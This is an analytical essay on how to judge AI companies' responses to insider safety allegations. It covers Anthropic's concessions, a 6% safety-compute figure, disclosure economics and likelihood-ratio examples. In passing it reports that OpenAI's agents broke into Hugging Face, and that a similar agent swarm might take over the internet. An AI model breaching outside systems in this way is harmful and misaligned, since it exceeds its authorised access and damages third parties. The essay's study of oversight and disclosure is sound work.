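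Other mistakes concern where the speakers worked. Huamani (2026), in another article called *‘Gambling with our lives’*, correctly reported that Coxon had spent three years at both companies, but Fortune's headline attributed all three years to Anthropic. And paddo listed Benton among the Anthropic researchers who had confirmed Coxon's account, then argued that the confirmation came from people still employed at the companies, but Benton had left two weeks earlier. A reader who counts the insiders who agree with a critic should check whether they still worked at the company when they spoke.

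### What Amodei agreed with

On 13 September, Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," according to paddo. The quote doesn't show which parts he agreed with. He could have said this even if he accepted all of Jacob's claims about the danger but none about Anthropic's conduct.

The same day, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) quoted him as saying, "For too long the industry lied" about the risks. This is strong blame, and it fits Coxon's complaint about executives who tone down their fears. But "the industry" is a broad term, and Amodei's own writing suggests that he was not mainly thinking of Anthropic.

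That writing is the best guide to what he conceded. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published the day before the CNN remark, Amodei (2026) says two things convinced him that AI companies must slow down: AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He thought that within 6–12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the whole internet, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That falls well short of killing everyone, but he expected the possible damage to keep growing, so it is fair to say he conceded most of the diagnosis.

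He conceded much less about blame. He wrote that Anthropic had "tried to prioritize caution over speed and prudence over profit", and that building the technology too fast would be reckless but not building it would leave it to authoritarian powers. He thought Anthropic should slow down now but had not been wrong to go fast before. Calls to pause AI in 2023 "made little sense" in his view, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about alignment.

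| Part of the allegation | Anthropic's spokesperson | Hubinger's first post | Amodei's essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis: AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Qualified: there are "unprecedented risks" | Conceded, over a longer period | Mostly conceded: catastrophic damage is possible |
| Blame: the companies are racing irresponsibly | Qualified: Anthropic's safeguards are strong | Qualified: Anthropic is "trying its best" | Qualified: Anthropic has tried to put caution first |
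| Remedy: perhaps a temporary ban on improving capabilities | Qualified: companies should pace releases together | Not addressed | Qualified: slow down without halting |

Nobody in the table denied that Anthropic was racing. Coxon and Amodei describe the company's reasoning in similar terms, which is that somebody will build this technology, so it had better be somebody careful. They disagree about whether that is a good enough reason to race, as Amodei believes. Records of how the company allocated its resources couldn't settle that disagreement, because it is partly about values and partly about what competitors would do if Anthropic stopped.

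### Coxon's remedies and Amodei's

Both men wanted AI to advance more slowly. They differed on how much more slowly, and on who should decide.

Coxon raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving models. Amodei wrote that pacing means taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm that they are, and that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thought an extra year or two before models became critically dangerous could greatly reduce the risk.

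Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would bring in outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and finally their governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which makes it possible to verify a slowdown but does not cause one. The second step would limit speed, but it needs other companies to agree and, for legal reasons, some help from government.

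According to paddo, Amodei agreed with the diagnosis and "prescribed the opposite". That is unfair, since a slowdown is not the opposite of a ban. The claim that the essay leaves Anthropic to set its own pace while evaluators watch is also misleading, because it ignores the second and third steps. But Coxon had objected to a private company making these decisions, and that will continue until somebody else takes those steps.

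In November, Amodei published a second essay, which brought him somewhat closer to Coxon. He set out principles for legislation, including what *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors. Amodei suggested making companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause.

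### Joe Benton's charge of underinvestment

Coxon said little about safety resources, but Joe Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks before him, discussed them. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, published on 11 September, Benton (2026) wrote that competition "pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety" because falling behind would be too damaging.

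"Every" includes Anthropic, and Benton was much better placed than Coxon to know about its safety work. He also thought it was "partly a matter of luck" that the company had not had an incident as bad as the Hugging Face break-in. But he gave no figures, named no team that had lacked resources, and wrote that the problem was "not about one particular company". A reader can't tell from his post whether Anthropic would need to spend 10% more on safety or ten times as much.

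Benton's remedies were more modest than Coxon's. He thought even holding progress at its present pace could be a win. He wanted companies to disclose how fast their models were improving, report more incidents and near misses, meet minimum standards for their safety frameworks and let independent assessors check that they did. He had a professional interest in independent assessment because he was about to join METR, but that doesn't make it a bad idea.

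Anthropic does not appear to have answered Benton directly. Amodei's essay came out the next day, and he must have written most of it before he could have read Benton's post. In one sentence relevant to the charge, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "always devoted a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing the risks and informing the public about them. He gave no number, so nobody could show that this is false. A company could devote a quarter of its efforts to safety, which most people would call substantial, and still be underinvesting if the problem needed half.

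Amodei also wrote that dealing with the risks would take "not just investing in risk prevention" but also slower progress. Amodei seems to assume that the investment was already there, which Benton was disputing. But the two agree on more than they disagree about. If models improved more slowly, the same number of safety researchers would have longer to study each one, which would relieve a shortage of testing time.

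### Amodei's answer to Nathan Calvin

In October 2026, Amodei answered Nathan Calvin, a critic from outside the company, by admitting that Anthropic had made some mistakes. He countered Calvin's list of complaints with a list of costly safety decisions.

A list like this is more useful than "we take safety seriously". It can disprove a sweeping charge, since a single real sacrifice is enough to refute, for example, the claim that a company never gives up money for safety. Outsiders can also check the items if they have dates and names.

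A company can't show that its critic's claims are false by listing its own safety measures. Suppose the critic lists five promises that the company broke, and the company lists five launches that it delayed. All ten items may be true. The delays did nothing to repair the broken promises, though putting the lists side by side makes them seem to offset each other. Readers still have to match the lists item by item, however impressive the company's list is.

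The company also chooses what goes on its list. Readers see the occasions when it gave something up for safety, but not those when it considered doing so and decided against it. Twenty sacrifices would be a good record if the company had 25 opportunities to make them, but a poor one if it had 500.

Outsiders also can't easily tell how much a decision cost, or whether safety was the only reason for it. Anthropic told Axios that it had delayed pretraining to improve security. That sounds expensive, but it would have cost less if the chips were late anyway, or if the company could use them for something else in the meantime. Better security, though welcome, wouldn't answer a complaint about staffing on an alignment team.

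Readers should judge an admission of mistakes by how specific it is. "We have made mistakes" is a stock statement that any company could make. A company concedes blame when it makes a statement like "We promised the team 20 units of compute and delivered two", and critics can hold the company to it.

### How much the candour is worth

The argument for valuing these replies is that they came while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, when few companies would want investors to read that the head of alignment science has no plan for the technology the company is trying to build. Hubinger posted it anyway, and Anthropic directed CNN to his follow-up instead of disowning him. A denial would have been more conventional, and would have left readers with one junior researcher's word against a large company's.

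Candour also had political consequences that Anthropic might not welcome, because people who want to restrict the company can now quote its own staff. Huamani reported that Senator Bernie Sanders said "the very people building this technology" admitted the danger, and that he promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. In Britain, Darren Jones called for a treaty on superintelligence.

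Anthropic had already said much of what it conceded. In March 2023 it wrote that making powerful AI reliably safe was an unsolved problem, that competition could lead companies to deploy it unsafely and that its own research might fail, according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*. Hubinger added a number and was blunter. Because the company has said the same thing for three years, it probably didn't invent it to answer this criticism, but repeating a concession is easier than making it for the first time.

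In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) made the commercial case against Amodei. He was willing to grant that Amodei's concern was genuine, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down. A leading company has less to lose from a limit on development speed than its competitors do, and Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing could work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". In a newsletter the same day, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) added that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share offering.

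That last point is a good test but a harsh one, since a delayed offering might have left Anthropic with less money for everything, including safety research. Still, Karpf is right to look for something the company would rather not give up. By that standard, Hubinger's post is valuable evidence about the diagnosis, because it was specific and awkward for his employer. Amodei's remark to CNN is very weak evidence by itself. His promise to let in evaluators is stronger evidence of a change in conduct than either, since Anthropic has begun to keep it.

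None of them had to accept any blame. To do that, someone at Anthropic would have had to name a decision, such as training a model too soon or leaving a safety team short of resources, and say it was wrong.

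## Judge how much a specific or vague reply should change your view

Companies rarely admit fault that precisely or deny it with figures. More often they reply vaguely or not at all, and readers have to decide how suspicious to be. A well-known argument in economics implies that readers should be very suspicious, but it depends on conditions that AI companies often don't meet.

### The disclosure argument

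The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. A seller that knows its product is good benefits from proving it, so buyers should assume that a seller that proves nothing knows something unfavorable about its product.

Suppose five companies give 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10% of their compute to safety. Outsiders know the five figures but not which company each belongs to. If nobody publishes, outsiders can only assume that every company is average, at 6%. The companies at 8% and 10% are better than that, so they publish. Outsiders then know that the other three average 4%, so the company at 6% publishes too. The remaining two average 3%, so the company at 4% publishes. The company at 2% gains nothing by publishing, but outsiders can now work out its figure because it is the only one that hasn't published.

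By the same reasoning, a company that could refute a former employee would do so, and a stock statement is as good as a confession. This only follows under certain conditions:

- The company knows the true figure.
- It can prove the figure, or outsiders will believe it anyway.
- Publishing costs it nothing.
- Everyone agrees on what the figure measures and whether higher is better.
- Outsiders know that the company has the figure, and notice when it doesn't publish.

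If any of these fails, companies with good news may keep quiet too, and outsiders can no longer tell them apart from the others.

### Innocent reasons for keeping quiet

Lawsuits can make publishing a reply expensive. Partners at the law firm Paul Hastings wrote in Fortune (2025) that shareholders' lawyers routinely cite reports by short sellers, investors who bet that a company's share price will fall and sometimes publish reports attacking it, as the moment the truth about a company came out. The lawyers could use a former employee's post in the same way. If the company answers the post, a mistake in the answer could lead to another claim. A company with patchy records may therefore prefer to say nothing, even when it believes the allegation is false.

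Staff privacy is a good reason not to discuss individuals, and it partly excuses OpenAI's vague statements about the three researchers it fired in October 2026. Even a headcount can reveal something personal if the team has only two or three members. But disclosing how many chips a team had wouldn't violate anyone's privacy.

A company that plans to sell shares to the public may also give a vague reply for legal reasons. US securities law restricts what it can say outside its official filings, so that it can't talk up the shares, and lawyers tend to cut anything they haven't checked. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic had filed its S-1, the main document for such a sale, by 27 October. These restrictions only partly excuse a vague reply, because a company can put a figure in the filing itself. Anthropic also kept publishing technical data about its models,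 most recently on 4 December.

Companies may also withhold details to protect trade secrets, which is the reason Anthropic gave for redacting much of METR's November assessment. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a proposal for tracking how much AI contributes to its own development, accepts that companies may be able to share some measurements only with governments or auditors. But trade secrecy is a weak excuse for withholding a single percentage that covers one past week.

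The hardest reason to dismiss is that companies have no agreed way to measure safety work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, proposed a definition of the work that makes models more capable, so that laws or voluntary commitments could limit it. They warned that the boundaries are too fuzzy for any definition to identify exactly which activities end up improving a model. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, noted that legitimate safety research can also advance capabilities. For example, a company might train a model to notice its own mistakes, which would make the model safer and more useful. The company could count all, half or none of that work as safety.

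An honest company that counts safety resources strictly might publish a share of 5% and look worse than a competitor that counts them loosely and publishes 15%. It could explain its definition, but many readers would see only the two percentages in a headline.

### A worked example

The *likelihood ratio* measures how much a reply should change a reader's view. It is the probability of the reply if the allegation is true, divided by its probability if the allegation is false. A ratio above 1 makes the allegation more believable, a ratio below 1 makes it less believable, and a ratio of 1 leaves the reader's view unchanged.

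Suppose a reader thinks the invented researcher, who says her team got a tenth of its promised compute, is as likely to be right as wrong. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance the company would respond with a figure that contradicts her if she is right, and a 30% chance if she is wrong. These probabilities are invented. The 5% allows for companies that lie, make a mistake or count something different. The 30% is low because innocent companies have many reasons to keep quiet.

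It is easier to see what follows by imagining 200 such allegations, of which 100 are true.

| What the company does | True allegations | False allegations | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the allegation is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes a contradicting figure | 5 | 30 | 0.17 | 14% |
| Publishes no such figure | 95 | 70 | 1.36 | 58% |

Companies publish a contradicting figure in 35 of the 200 cases, and the employee is right in only 5 of those. A figure should therefore lower the reader's belief that the employee is right from 50% to about 14%. If the company publishes no figure, or only a stock statement, that belief should rise from 50% to only about 58%, because most companies publish no such figure whether or not the employee is right.

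The result is very different if innocent companies usually publish. Suppose they would do so 90% of the time.

| What the company does | True allegations | False allegations | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the allegation is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes a contradicting figure | 5 | 90 | 0.06 | 5% |
| Publishes no such figure | 95 | 10 | 9.5 | 90% |

Now the absence of a figure raises the reader's belief to about 90%, close to what follows from Grossman and Milgrom's argument. Readers who disagree about how damning a vague reply is may disagree only about how often an innocent company would be specific.

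Readers can adjust the probability that an innocent company would answer to suit the allegation. It should be low on the day a complaint appears or if the answer would reveal current plans, and higher if the question is narrow, old and easy to answer, such as where the seven members of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team went in February 2026. If an innocent company would answer 60% of the time, the lack of an answer raises a reader's belief in the allegation from 50% to about 70%.

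The right estimate also depends on how likely the reader thought the allegation was before the company replied. A reader who thought it was 80% likely to be true, perhaps because several people had made it independently, should still put it at about 40% if the reply gives a contradicting figure. If the reply gives no such figure, the reader should raise the estimate to only 84%.

A company that never publishes compute figures will be vague each time for the same reason, so its later vague replies add almost nothing to the first. Treating five such replies as independent, each with a ratio of 1.36, would wrongly take a reader from 50% to 82%.

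A figure is more useful if it is hard for the company to fake. Suppose an auditor has checked it, which cuts the chance that a company publishes a false one from 5% to 1%. A contradicting figure then lowers the reader's belief in the allegation to about 3% instead of 14%. All of this assumes that the figure contradicts the allegation itself and not a different claim the company has substituted for it.

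### How people interpret silence

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the disclosure argument in a laboratory game. One player, the sender, had private information and could disclose or withhold it, but couldn't lie about it. The other, the receiver, had to act without knowing what the sender had withheld.

Senders tended to disclose favourable information and withhold unfavourable information, much as the argument predicts. How much they withheld depended on what they expected receivers to do, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were too trusting when a sender disclosed nothing, unless they got repeated feedback on how their decisions had turned out. An earlier version of the paper, also called *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, reports that senders disclosed less often than the theory predicts, which they could do without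 losing out because so many receivers were too trusting.

A VoxEU article on this research concludes that policymakers should help customers "understand the sound of silence". People who follow AI companies seem to need the same help, because they rarely get the feedback that made receivers more sceptical. An allegation about compute may never be settled, so someone who trusted a vague reply in 2024 may still not know whether that was a mistake.

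The game doesn't show how sceptical those readers should be. Its senders had no lawyers or competitors, and no colleagues to protect, and everyone agreed on what the information meant. Bad news was the obvious explanation for a sender's silence, but a company's silence usually has several possible explanations. Readers can also be too sceptical. A critic who treats every "no comment" as a confession is using the 90% from the second table when 30% may be closer to the truth.

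### Checkable details in true and false accounts

Psychologists have studied the related question of whether people who tell the truth include more details that someone could check. Galit Nahari, Aldert Vrij and colleagues developed the *verifiability approach*, which is based on the idea that liars want to sound detailed but avoid details that could expose them. For example, a liar might describe a long walk alone, while an honest person might mention paying by card in a shop.

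In Nahari, Vrij and Fisher's *The verifiability approach*, 87 people gave written statements, 44 of them after committing a mock crime. Before writing, half of the participants learned that it would matter whether investigators could check their details. According to the paper's subtitle, this warning made it easier to tell truths from lies, even though it also told liars what to fake. Honest people can respond to such a warning by adding receipts and witnesses, which liars usually don't have.

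*The verifiability approach to deception detection*, by Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues, describes a later replication that found a smaller difference. All 72 participants wrote that they had spent the time on ordinary campus activities, but some had actually stolen an exam. Everyone knew that the researchers would look for checkable details. Honest participants gave more of them, by 0.50 standard deviations, compared with 1.14 in the original experiment. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.02 to 0.98.

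*The Verifiability Approach*, by Palena, Caso and colleagues, combined 20 results covering 1,532 people and found that honest people gave more checkable details than liars, by an average of 0.42 standard deviations. If the number of details follows a bell curve in both groups, about 58% of honest people and 42% of liars would be above the midpoint between the two averages. An account above that midpoint is therefore about 1.4 times as likely to come from an honest person as from a liar. A reader who started at 50% should lower their belief in an allegation to about 42% after a detailed denial, a much smaller drop than the fall to 14% in the invented example.

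The two numbers measure different things. The psychologists counted details that someone *could* check, whether or not anyone did. The invented figure directly contradicts the allegation, and a company would risk more by faking it. A specific reply is valuable mostly because the company could be caught if it were false, so readers shouldn't be impressed by dates and names that nobody can check.

Another reason not to apply the 1.4 directly to companies is that the participants were individuals who knew whether they were lying. A spokesperson may not know whether an allegation is true, and colleagues and lawyers may have removed details from the statement. Palena and colleagues also found that the size of the difference depended on whether people were describing an event. A rushed week of testing is an event, but a ten-month shortage of compute is much less like one. A company can also give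 a vague statement that avoids answering the allegation without lying.

Reporters can still use the finding about warnings when they ask a company for comment, for example by adding, "Please include anything our readers could check, such as a date, a document or a figure." This makes it easier for an honest company to be specific, so continued vagueness a month later is slightly more suspicious. The research also applies to former employees, and one who gives dates and names witnesses deserves more belief than one who doesn't.

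### How companies answer short sellers

Few disputes about safety resources have ended with a clear answer, so there is no good record of which replies came from companies that were right. Short sellers have had many more public disputes with companies, and some of those ended clearly. *Responding to Activist Short Sellers* (Brendel and Ryans, 2021) examines 351 critical reports that 25 short sellers published about US-listed companies between 1996 and 2018. It records how each company responded within two weeks and what later happened to the company.

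Companies responded to only 31% of the reports. Some did so in more than one way.

| Response | Share of all reports |
|---|---|
| Denied the claims | 28% |
| Gave investors additional information | 12% |
| Sued the short seller or threatened to | 6% |
| Started an internal investigation led by outside lawyers | 4% |
| Did not respond | 69% |

About nine in ten of the companies that responded issued a denial, but only about four in ten gave additional information. No company in the sample simply admitted that the short seller was right.

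Companies that didn't respond had fewer bad outcomes later than those that did, such as an enforcement action by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or removal from a stock exchange. The disclosure argument implies the opposite. The likely explanation is that many companies ignored weak reports. Only 24% responded when their share price held up relatively well, compared with 52% of the companies whose shares did worst. Companies were also more likely to respond if the report contained new evidence.

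Brendel and Ryans give several reasons why a company might not respond to a short seller's report. It may not have noticed the report, or may fear that responding would give the short seller more credibility. Its managers may be unsure of the facts and worry about liability if they get something wrong. A company that knows the report is accurate also has a reason to keep quiet, because a confession would fully convince investors, who only half believe short sellers.

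General Electric's experience shows why a confident denial isn't enough reason to dismiss an allegation. In August 2019 an analyst accused the company of accounting fraud, and its shares fell 11% in a day. The company published a rebuttal, and the shares recovered. The SEC investigated anyway and found violations related to issues in the analyst's report. In December 2020 General Electric agreed to pay $200 million to settle.

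The companies that started internal investigations were more likely than the others to face SEC enforcement and to lose their stock exchange listing, probably because directors order an expensive investigation only when an allegation looks credible. This doesn't apply to OpenAI's investigation of the researchers it fired, because OpenAI was investigating their conduct rather than a complaint they had made.

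The comparison with AI companies is loose. Short sellers profit when the share price falls, while former employees who speak out often risk losing money. Most of the reports concerned a company's business or accounts, which regulators and auditors examine, but a company could deprive its safety team of compute for years without any regulator noticing. Brendel and Ryans also found only a correlation between silence and good outcomes.

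Two of Brendel and Ryans's findings are still useful. First, companies tend to respond when millions of people have seen an allegation and it contains new evidence, so silence in those cases is a little more telling. Ignoring an obscure complaint is normal and is hardly evidence at all. Second, they found no sign that companies responded to the 56 anonymous reports at a different rate, or that the outcomes differed. Short sellers' anonymity is not quite the same as that of a newspaper's source, whose identity the reporter knows, but the result is a reason not to dismiss an allegation just because it is anonymous.

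### Anthropic's 6% figure

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that safety work had used about 6% of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Former employees and companies usually discuss safety resources in less specific terms.

The figure is a share of Anthropic's research and development compute, which excludes the chips that answer customers' questions. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) illustrates the large difference this choice makes with a sample disclosure for an AI company. In that example, 64% of all compute goes to research that improves capabilities, 4% to other research (mainly safety), and 4% to running classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous uses of the models.

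| What the company reports | Safety's share in the sample disclosure |
|---|---|
| Safety research as a share of all compute | 4% |
| Safety research as a share of research compute | About 6% |
| Safety research and classifiers as a share of all compute | 8% |

The company could honestly publish any of these numbers. Gan found that at least 73% of one frontier lab's compute spending in 2026 went on something other than serving paying customers. If all of that were research, 6% of research compute would be a little over 4% of the total.

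The definition of safety work matters just as much, and EconoTimes doesn't give one. Anyone who wants to use the figure in an argument should check whether Anthropic's own methods count pre-launch tests, training Claude to refuse dangerous requests, or work that makes a model both safer and more capable. Westover and Sheffield count doubtful cases as capabilities work, which would tend to make the safety share smaller.

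The estimate covers eight days, which is too short a period to show whether safety's share of compute is rising or falling. In a filing that Gan quotes, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool", so it can move chips from one use to another. Safety's share may have been unusually low if a big training run was under way in mid-July, or unusually high if the company was between runs.

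Anthropic itself warned that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so safety's share of compute doesn't directly show how much effort goes into it, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. This is a fair point, because a researcher can spend a month studying a model's behavior with very few chips. But researchers also design their projects around the compute they expect to get. Members of OpenAI's Superalignment team said a shortage had held back their more ambitious ideas, so low use doesn't prove that a safety team had all the compute it wanted.

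#### What the figure could answer

Anthropic didn't offer the 6% as a reply to anyone. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents compute as one of three things the public should be able to follow, along with how much AI research AI does itself and how well people oversee AI agents. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) describes the measurements as part of a plan to slow AI down that Dario Amodei had published days earlier.

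Anthropic is unlikely to have prepared the statement to answer two former employees, although it came out nine days after Jacob Coxon resigned and six days after Joe Benton published his criticism. According to IT之家, the statement also drew on about 15,000 research tasks from July and more than a billion decisions by AI agents in August, which is a lot to put together in nine days.

A figure that a company publishes for another purpose can be better evidence than one it picks to rebut an allegation, because the company had less reason to look for a flattering number. But such a figure is also less likely to measure what the allegation is about.

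| Possible allegation | Could Anthropic use the 6% to answer it? |
|---|---|
| Safety gets less than 1% of Anthropic's research compute | Yes, for that week and by its own definition |
| Safety's share has fallen since last year | No, because there is no earlier figure to compare |
| One team received a tenth of what the company promised it | No, because the figure covers every team |
| Testers had too little time before a launch | No, because the figure isn't about time |
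| Every frontier company underinvests in safety | No, because people disagree about how much is enough |

The last row is Benton's complaint. He didn't say what share would be enough, so supporters and critics of Anthropic can both cite the 6%. Gan mentions a 2024 proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues that at least a third of AI research budgets should go to safety and ethical use. The 6% is far below that, but a budget includes salaries as well as compute, and salaries may be a much larger part of the cost of safety research than of training. For the same reason, the figure doesn't contradict Amodei's claim that Anthropic devotes a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to the risks, though a reader who assumed this included compute may have expected more.

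The 6% figure should change a reader's view of Benton's complaint very little, because Anthropic could have published it whether or not he was right. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1. The figure would be strong evidence against a claim that Anthropic's safety researchers got almost no compute. It can't be compared with OpenAI's 20% pledge, which was a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

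### What a competitor's silence means now

Anthropic has weakened some of the excuses other companies could give for not publishing a safety share. They can't easily say that the figure is too secret for any company to release. They also can't say that nobody knows how to measure it, because Anthropic explained its methods so that others could use them. It is also harder to argue that outsiders couldn't check the result, because Anthropic, according to Wheatley, called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

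The disclosure argument suggests that a company devoting 10% of its research compute to safety could publish the figure and look better than Anthropic. If a company doesn't publish its figure, outsiders might reasonably suspect that its share is lower. Anthropic's 6% is not especially impressive, so a company doesn't have to be exceptional to beat it.

Something similar recently happened with *pretraining loss*, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss curve going back to GPT-3.5. Anthropic's chief science officer followed with his own company's curve on 4 December, writing in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that labs rarely share this kind of data and that he was "responding in kind". One company's disclosure can evidently lead to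 another's within weeks. But both curves show steady improvement, so neither company had to publish bad news.

A competitor may still have innocent reasons to withhold its figure. It might classify its work differently, so that its 10% would be 4% by Anthropic's method. It might expect reporters to ask for the figure every month and write a story each time it fell, even if the cause was only a large training run. Its lawyers may also still object to publishing, even though Anthropic's lawyers agreed to it.

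So the chance that an innocent company would publish a figure has probably gone up, but not to 90%. Suppose it has risen from 30% to 50%, and a former employee says that safety research gets a negligible share of the company's compute. If the company publishes no figure, a reader who thought the allegation was 50% likely to be true should now go to about 66%, instead of the 58% that was right before the rise. This applies only to allegations about the overall share, because the lack of a company-wide figure is no evidence about whether managers rushed a test or overruled a safety team.

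A company's silence would be much stronger evidence if regular disclosure became normal. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their compute between AI research, safety research and outside customers, and that independent auditors check the reports. The auditors would have to confirm that the compute they can see is used as the company says, and that the company has no hidden compute. The second task is harder, since a company could report a generous safety share of its declared chips and train its next model on chips it hadn't declared. If every other frontier company accepted such audits, one that refused would have few innocent explanations, and a reader could reasonably move towards the 90% in the second table.
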